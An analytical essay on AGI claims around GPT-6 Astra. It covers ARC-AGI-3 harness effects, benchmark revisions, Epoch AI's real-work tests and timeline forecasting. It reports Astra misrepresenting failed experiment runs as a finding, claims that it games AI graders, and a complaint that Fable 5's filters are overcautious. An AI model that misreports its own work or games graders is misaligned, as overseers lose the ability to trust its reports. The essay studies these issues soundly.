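ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. It discards the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. According to OpenAI, it also drops the oldest messages once the record of a game passes 175,000 characters. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's tools for managing memory. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning.

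ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off has no reasoning to lose between moves. But if so, keeping the reasoning can't explain why the adapter added more than 60 points in the first row. Much of that gap is probably due to how each harness handles older messages.

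The adapter also made the test cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter.

### Which score is fairer

OpenAI argued for the second kind of harness in July, while trying to explain Sol's poor results. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products ChatGPT and Codex let them do so. With the standard harness, Sol had to work out the game afresh before every move. Human testers remember what they tried and why, so a comparison with people seems fairer if the model can remember too. OpenAI also notes that customers use its models with these settings on.

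ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it lets testers compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. That belief is reasonable, since the harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game. A person who kept losing their train of thought could still write down the rules they had discovered, and a model with general intelligence should be able to learn to do the same.

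A tailored harness can also raise other models' scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from a score of 30.2% to completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A near-perfect score with a tailored harness is therefore weak evidence that Astra is more capable than its rivals.

Astra's 99.9% is the better measure of whether it can learn an unfamiliar game, because few people would use the model with its memory removed. Its score on the standard harness is better for measuring its lead over other models. Many news reports, including TNW's, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows the same two numbers side by side and mentions Astra's different harness in a footnote.

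Astra's advance was large even in a fair comparison. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7%, eight times Sol's score. OpenAI found that its two memory settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. If they had raised its score on the unpublished games by the same proportion, Sol would have scored about 22% there, less than a quarter of Astra's result with the adapter.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change in frontier models. It had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to learn a new game, but with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

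The next models narrowed the gap between scores with different harnesses. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% with the standard harness. The best standard score had risen from under 1% to 79% in eight months. If it keeps rising, the debate over harnesses will soon matter less than what the games don't test.

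### What one test leaves out

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence. He doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist, because AGI is meant to be general. He is also confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

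Walsh would probably be right, but a few such failures would rule out AGI only under a standard as strict as Hassabis's, not under OpenAI's Charter. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the Charter's focus on economically valuable work. She thinks it is a poor threshold for intelligence because what counts as valuable work depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward.

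Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks, the technology behind these models, do well on problems like those in their training data and poorly on unfamiliar ones. Astra's result is evidence against a strong version of this view, because the games were new to the model and came without instructions. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, because ARC Prize has published 25 demonstration games that developers can use to prepare a model for the general style of the test, even if they can't see the games used for scoring.

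Sol's record fits the milder version well. By July it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known open problem in mathematics, yet it scored less than 8% on puzzle games that look much easier and that ordinary people can play. Part of the reason for the low score was a setting in the standard harness, the software around the model used in that test.

### An index that hardly moved

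Astra showed almost no advance on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It scored 61.2 points in OpenAI's own launch table, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Gains and losses on the individual tests cancelled each other out. Of the questions Sol did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 92% and declined to answer the rest. Astra gave a wrong answer to 51%. TNW reports that Astra's rating for long office projects rose by about 80 points on a chess-style scale, while its rating on a different set of economically useful tasks fell by about as much. A fall of 80 points means the older model would win about 61% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra also did worse at customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

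TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis then changed the index twice within about a week. It removed GPQA Diamond, on which the best models already had close to perfect scores, and added harder tests of command-line work and office automation. It also raised the share of private test material, which companies cannot train on, from 20% to 45%. On the new version, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points and Sol scored 47. Astra's lead over Sol, its predecessor, had grown from almost nothing to six points, though neither model had changed.

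Neither version of the index was wrong. An index is an average, so the choice of tests determines how much each skill counts. The old version gave weight to questions both models could already answer, while the new one gave more weight to tasks on which Astra had improved. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found the same unevenness on Epoch AI's index, where Astra came first overall and set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

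### The revised launch figures

OpenAI also changed some of its figures after publishing them. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered results. Astra's reported rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's reported score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%.

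Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, called the practice "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under slightly different conditions until the score improves. They also complained that OpenAI's system card gave almost no details of the internal test of false statements, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered the milder explanation that scores often change in the last hours before a launch because the company is still settling the final version of the model and its harness. OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

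Because a model's score varies between runs, a company can raise the score it reports by testing the model repeatedly and choosing the best result. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of two points. The best of six runs will be, on average, about 2.5 points above the model's true average. If a company compares its own model's best run out of six with a single run of a rival's model, its model will appear about 2.5 points better on average even if the two are equally good.

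The launch post reports each model's highest score at any level of effort, which explains one of the changes that journalists noticed. The draft that OpenAI sent them before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at maximum effort, 98.6%, and the published post gave its score at high effort, 99.9%. The six scores with that harness ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so picking the best one made little difference compared with the choice of harness, which changed the score by 37 points.

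At least one revision narrowed Astra's lead. OpenAI raised Sol's score from 5.5% to 11.5% on a test of attacks against recent software flaws, using a level of reasoning that customers can't buy. Reuel and Hardy's complaint about missing details is more serious than the revisions, because outsiders can't check an internal test without knowing how many questions it has.

### The case for an AGI era

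OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system that can do many kinds of work without supervision. The launch post describes progress in both range and independence, so Brockman's claim does not depend on ARC-AGI-3. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. The score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business processes with many steps, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on a test of scientific work at a computer's command line. Astra also became much better at transcribing printed music for string quartets, a skill with little connection to programming.

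The way Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games is also evidence for general ability. It turned each new game into a short set of rules and kept notes in a shorthand it invented. In an extra trial, ARC Prize let it run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added parts to handle guards and moving patrols as it met them.

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics, because an open problem has no known solution to train a model on, and the choice of harness cannot make a false proof true. OpenAI published two new results on prime numbers with the launch. Mathematicians had known for years that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that limit to 240. Astra helped to lower it to 186. Greg Burnham, the head of benchmarks at Epoch AI, called this the "end of one era, start of another" in a comment that OpenAI quotes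 in its post.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four. The analysis also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

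These results show that progress is not limited to benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence that the ability is general. A mathematician can state a problem exactly, and a computer can often check the proof, so a team of AI agents can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Few jobs have such a clear test of success, and some, such as arguing a case in court, don't allow thousands of attempts with only the best one counted.

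### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure what happens without that kind of test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models that attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. It came out on 17 November, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

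In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents a selection of his regular tasks. The agents failed them all, but Ho expected AI to succeed by the end of the decade. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the organisation expanded the experiment in October to six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant background themselves and use the same kinds of tools as the staff.

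In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch AI staff graded the work by hand against a rubric of what they would expect from a human colleague. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model. Every piece of work in the test would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it.

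The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They were worse at tasks that required judgement or picking up an unstated pattern from examples. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, it produced a chart with far too much information despite receiving many examples, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

GPT-6 Astra's worst mistake was harder to spot. While running a small trial experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who read only Astra's conclusions could have believed them, and would have had to check how it ran the experiment to find the mistake.

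A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier items on the list and missed the hard ones. Also, if a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, the chance that it meets all ten is 0.65 to the tenth power, or about 1.3%.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
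|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The requirements of real work are not independent, but the pattern helps explain why benchmark scores can rise for years while few people hand over whole tasks, and why that may then change quickly. A rise from 65% to 85% still leaves most work needing correction. A further rise to 95% makes more than half of it acceptable.

The same effect appears in *Agents' Last Exam*. Claude Fable 5 fully passed 22.0% of the tasks, but its score in OpenAI's launch table is 48.7%. The higher figure probably includes credit for partly finished tasks. IBTimes UK says OpenAI gave such credit when it compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher in that comparison, which left out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had needed a fallback model.

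Epoch AI's test has limits. It covers only one research organisation, and the people who wrote the standard also do the jobs being tested. The test is also biased towards showing failure. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the organisation removes every task that models master, the finding that "none met the standard" could remain true while AI takes over more and more of the work.

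### Other evidence from paid work

A larger test, the Remote Labor Index, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. A project counts as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good, and unfinished work gets no credit. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 automated 15.8%, about twice as many as Opus 4.8. Part of the increase came from better harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. Fable 5 still failed on more than five out of six projects, but its success rate was about six times that of the best agent when the test came out.

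Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. His standard for AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Given one request, the model worked out how to control a small USB keyboard that has no public instructions and turned it into a console with six games. When Mollick told it to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick found that the model still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks. These gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

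Users of GPT-6.2 Astra reported a similar problem. Mowshowitz thinks the model is extremely good at hard, well-defined problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. It also seems skilled at producing what an AI grader will reward. If so, tests that use AI graders will overstate how useful it is, and slow grading by hand, like Epoch AI's, will become more important.

Naam argues that benchmarks in general overstate AI models' ability at real work. He finds that the gap between benchmark scores and real work is growing, based on OpenAI's and Google's records of their own AI use. He has little comparable data from Anthropic.

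### From more code to more software

Even when AI does a task well, the result may not be worth much more to customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

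A simple calculation shows how both numbers can be true. Suppose that coding used to take 36% of the time needed for a release, and that planning, review, testing and approval took the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else as it was, a release takes 77% as long as before:

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

A team can then finish about 30% more releases in the same time. The 36% share is only the value that would make the figures fit, and other explanations are possible. Programmers may be putting more into each release, or writing code they would not have thought worth the effort before. The flat downloads make it less likely that they are putting more into each release, unless few customers wanted the extra features.

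### Whether organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a general argument from this kind of result. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations, more than the models' abilities, will determine how fast it affects society. A hospital that buys a better model still has to decide who checks its advice and who is responsible for mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits both the mathematical results and Epoch AI's test.

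The main reply is that AI research may be an exception. An AI company does not have to persuade a hospital or a regulator before it uses its own model to write code and run experiments. It can measure many of the results, and it has a strong reason to reorganise its work around the model. METR found that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast, which suggests that at least one company has already reorganised in this way. If better research then produced models that could handle open-ended work, other organisations would have to adapt less, because they could give a model a job much as they would give one to a new employee.

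AI's ability to do the open-ended part of research is less certain. Buntz describes an experiment in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to answer a research question and write a paper. The questions came from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and those papers' authors graded the results. The agents reviewed the literature and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak ideas and made poor use of criticism, and the graders would have rejected the agents' papers. The experiment took place before OpenAI released Astra, and two research questions are too few to show how often agents fail.

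Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, though they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. Their argument is about AI's effects, so it does not contradict an early date for AGI. A company could build a system that outperforms people at most valuable work while most employers were still deciding whether to give it access to their accounts. AGI would then have arrived by a definition based on ability, though someone who judged by economic effects could reasonably say that it had not.

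## How far one model should move a forecast

Even if a new model is clearly above the trend, how far it should move a forecast depends on two other things: what the forecaster believed before, and how surprising the score would be if nothing had changed. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the forecast unchanged.

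### A worked example

Suppose a company's models have been gaining 14 points a year on a capability index, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has just doubled to 28. The company's last model was on the trend line. Two months later, the company releases a model 5.8 points above that line. Anthropic reported this distance for Mythos Preview, but the other numbers are only illustrative.

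At the old pace, the new model should have been on the line. At the doubled pace, it should have been 2.3 points above it, because an extra 14 points a year comes to 2.3 points in two months. The actual score missed the first expectation by 5.8 points and the second by 3.5. If models scatter around their expected scores in a bell curve with standard deviation s, the likelihood ratio is:

exp((5.8² − 3.5²) / 2s²)

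With a standard deviation of 3 points, the ratio is about 3.3. This raises the odds that the pace has doubled from 1:9 to 3.3:9, a 27% chance. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the ratio is about 120 and the chance is 93%. Two people who agree on the score and the prior chance can therefore reach very different forecasts if they disagree about how noisy the scores are. In Epoch AI's data, record holders typically fall about 1.2 points from the trend line, which supports the smaller standard deviation, but Mythos Preview's score had large error bars, which support the larger one.

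The forecaster also has to count ordinary models. A new model on the old line should lower the 10% chance to 8% if the standard deviation is 3 points, or to 3% if it is 1.5. Someone who updates only on striking models will gradually move their forecast earlier even if progress is steady. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a single model has less than a 3% chance of landing at least 5.8 points above the line by luck, but the chance that at least one of a dozen models will do so is 28%.

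### Adding a one-off jump

The example so far allows only two possibilities, so any evidence against an unchanged pace is evidence for a doubled one. But an unusually large training run can raise one model's score without changing the pace afterwards. Suppose the forecaster gives this third possibility a 10% chance too, with any jump from 0 to 10 points equally likely, and lowers the chance that nothing has changed to 80%.

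To turn these chances into a date, suppose also that AGI was 84 index points away when the previous model came out. The number is invented. Covering that distance would take six years at the old pace and three at the doubled pace. Before the new model appears, the average wait is 68 months, with or without the third possibility.

| Possibilities considered | Standard deviation | Pace unchanged | One-off jump | Pace doubled | Average wait |
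|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 points | 73% | n/a | 27% | 62 months |
| Two | 1.5 points | 7% | n/a | 93% | 38 months |
| Three | 3 points | 51% | 28% | 21% | 63 months |
| Three | 1.5 points | 1% | 84% | 15% | 62 months |

When scores are precise, allowing for a one-off jump cuts the chance of a doubled pace from 93% to 15%. The forecast then moves by about six months instead of two and a half years. Two months at a doubled pace should have added only 2.3 points to the model's lead, which is too little to explain its gain well. A jump of about six points fits much better.

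The result is not very sensitive to the prior chances. If the forecaster starts by giving a one-off jump only a 5% chance, the chance of a doubled pace is 26% with precise scores. To get back near 93%, the forecaster would have to think one-off jumps almost impossible, which is hard to justify when companies sometimes train much larger models.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts in April and August

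The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts every few months and gives its reasons, so readers can see how much a single model moved them. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project gave several reasons, including METR's revised task suite and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, three new models from three companies.

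One reason did rest on a single model. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, and he lowered this to one-year tasks because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change brings the forecast forward by about six months. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Going from one hour, roughly the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, to a working year takes about 11 doublings, so this change brings the forecast forward by around 16 months. The group's actual forecasting model makes later doublings faster, which shrinks both effects, but the new doubling time still mattered more than his impression of Opus 4.6.

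By August the group had two more ways to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have. One method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the capability index. The forecaster then has to guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

The group's favourite method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the level for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive in about 21 months, or May 2028.

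Mythos Preview could have distorted the forecast by making the doubling time too short. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the second survey was about Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. The group therefore treated the model as if it had come out later, when that trend would have reached its score. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months also reflected the views of other researchers who thought growth was slower.

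With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a two-month doubling time would have put the Automated Coder in spring 2027, and a 3.5-month doubling time would have put it in November 2027. Correcting for one exceptional model therefore changed the forecast by about half a year. After all the changes, the group's forecasts were only slightly earlier than in April.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admitted that its existing views might have influenced the choices.

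### Chollet's revision after GPT-6 Astra

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, brought his AGI forecast forward after GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September. He said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The article does not give his new date.

A single model can justify a large change in a forecast if its results contradict a prediction the forecast relied on. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If a forecaster used that definition and expected AI to keep learning new games less efficiently than people, Astra's result removed one of their main reasons for thinking AGI was far off.

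Astra scored about as high as a forecaster who relied on a general index would have expected. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI gives it a score of 166, and the trend line that Epoch AI fitted to models up to June reaches 165.3 on the day OpenAI released Astra. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculated its scores after fitting the trend, but it puts Astra only about two or three weeks ahead of the trend. How much a forecaster should update depends on whether they think learning new games or average performance across many benchmarks is the better guide to AGI.

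Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and achieved a near-perfect score with a tailored harness. If Chollet's prediction was about models running under the standard conditions, the first score is the relevant one. If it was about any system that a company could build around a model, the second score counts as well.

### The November revision

The biggest change came on 10 November and was not a reaction to a new model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's assessment of Anthropic as the largest single influence. METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

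All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave TED-AI, which is AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

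One of their methods works much like Bayes' rule. Their computer model generates many possible futures, and they kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November is slower than the growth in most of the futures they had kept.

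They compared this with simpler calculations. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to investigate) along a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The second method ignores any further acceleration from automation, which makes its date later, but employees may exaggerate the speed-up, which would make it earlier.

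Filtering on 1.7 treats METR's estimate as certain, but the estimate came with a wide range and may be wrong. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 by November. Suppose a forecaster began at 4% and thought METR was eight times as likely to report such a speed-up if it was real as if it was not. Bayes' rule then gives a 25% chance that it was real. The eight is another illustrative number, and a forecaster who trusted METR more would choose a higher one.

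There is also a good argument for moving further than 25%. If a model gave less than 4% to something that then apparently happened, the model may be bad, and its old probabilities would then deserve little weight. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They also had other evidence, including figures Anthropic had published on how much of its research was done by AI, so their revised dates are more than a mechanical response to one report. However, outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence that persuaded METR.

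The change also shows how quickly an assessment of the overall pace can reverse. In August the group judged the world to be moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, its scenario about the automation of AI research. In November it judged that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of that scenario.

### Expert panels and their record

Many other experts expect AGI much later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) reports a median date of 2050 from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person. It answered between 20 April and 11 May, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but before Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment.

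This panel and the AI Futures Project disagreed, at least when they answered, about how fast AI will improve. Their different definitions do not explain the gap between their forecasts. Apart from the limit on cost, TED-AI is at least as demanding as LEAP's standard, yet Lifland and colleagues put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at up to 65%.

In October the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its nine predictions for the next year with "AGI 2027". It gave no definition, so nobody will be able to grade this prediction fairly, as Lee points out. The report is unusual, though, in grading its own forecasts. It counted two of its ten predictions for the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

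Forecasters' past results give some reason to prefer the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what these leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

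Todd's forecasts on the LEAP panel were more optimistic than most, but he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

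These misses came mostly from underrating a trend. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. Progress continued at the new pace. He could have avoided much of the error by giving more weight to the combined results of several models, without reacting strongly to any one of them.

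Forecasters can be wrong about benchmarks without being equally wrong about AGI. Most, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now. If a forecaster's date for AGI depends on how quickly AI becomes useful across ordinary jobs, misjudging its progress in mathematics may justify only a small change to that date.

### How people read GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5

People have drawn conclusions about AGI from single models before. In 2023, Microsoft researchers called their paper on an early version of GPT-4 *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3, and some commentators took its results on the original ARC-AGI test as a sign that AGI was close. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many thought it showed that progress had plateaued. With Epoch AI's later data, we can compare these reactions with the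 trend.

| Model | Release | ECI score | Trend line on that date | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 | +3.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |

GPT-4 belongs to the slower trend for models without reasoning training. Its lead of 3.2 points equals about six months of progress at that pace, though the 90% interval for its score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. No model beat it on the index until Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, and then by only 0.3 points. Anyone who took GPT-4 as the start of faster progress would have been about 18 months early, because progress sped up only when reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

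The case of o3 is less clear. When OpenAI released it, it was only 1.4 points above the trend for reasoning models, but nobody could have estimated that trend in December 2024, when only two record-setting reasoning models existed. Measured against the older, slower trend, o1-mini was 4.0 points above, o1 8.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5 and o3 10.7. People who took o3 as a sign of faster progress were right about the pace. By its release, they also had much better evidence than o3 alone, because four record-setting models from two companies had scored progressively further above the older trend.

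A straight line fitted only to the five earlier reasoning models that set records predicts a score of 150.5 for GPT-5's release date, half a point above its actual score. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing GPT-5's score at 150, but this doesn't force the other models' scores to follow a trend that leads there. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4, but regular users had already received most of that gain from models released in between. It beat the previous record holder, o3-pro, by 2.5 points. Some of the disappointment may have arisen because people expected a larger improvement from a new version number.

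The disappointment also affected careful forecasts. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. Its author had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. The conclusion drew on the whole year's progress, including several large training runs, and did not treat GPT-5 as a plateau.

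GPT-5's failure to reach that level had seemed important, but newer models soon passed it. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5. In a later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author expected faster progress in 2026 and admitted having underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. AI's time horizon on those tasks seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, not about four times as the author had expected. So what people concluded from GPT-5 had depended partly on which tasks they looked at.

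### Why three cases are too few

GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 are a poor sample because they are famous for the strong reactions they drew. Some models that caused little excitement might have deserved more. People also drew different conclusions from the three models. Someone can be right that a model marks faster progress but wrong that AGI is a year away, and the date of AGI under the stricter definitions is still unknown.

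Epoch AI's list of 13 record-setting reasoning models allows a broader test of whether the latest gain predicts the next one. Of the 12 gains from one record holder to the next, seven were faster than the trend and five were slower. Five of the seven faster gains were followed by a slower one. The last gain on the list was slower, and the other four slower gains were each followed by a faster one. A forecaster who assumed that the next gain would fall on the same side of the trend as the latest one would have been wrong nine times out of 11.

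This is roughly what chance variation around a steady trend would produce. A model that lands above the trend by chance makes the gain before it look fast and the gain after it look slow. However, the list is short, and the trend line was fitted to the same 13 models. The list also covers a period with no second break in the trend as large as the one in 2024. When such a break comes, the first model to show it will look like another outlier, and a forecaster who has learned to ignore outliers will probably be slow to notice the break.

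## What complaints about guardrails and talk of AGI leave out

When people argue about how near AGI is, they can pay too little attention to what a new model does now. Addy Osmani raised this worry in the summer of 2026, after using Claude Fable 5 for a few weeks. He called the model a step change and the most capable he had used for real work, and compared its ability to having a colleague who notices what you missed. He found its safety filters overcautious but thought Anthropic could soon fix them.

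Complaints about filters and talk of AGI are separate distractions. The complaints concern whether a particular person can use the model's ability today, while talk of AGI concerns what that ability implies for later models. Narrower filters would help a medical physicist even if AGI were 50 years away, and an accountant who never triggers a filter can still wonder whether AGI is near.

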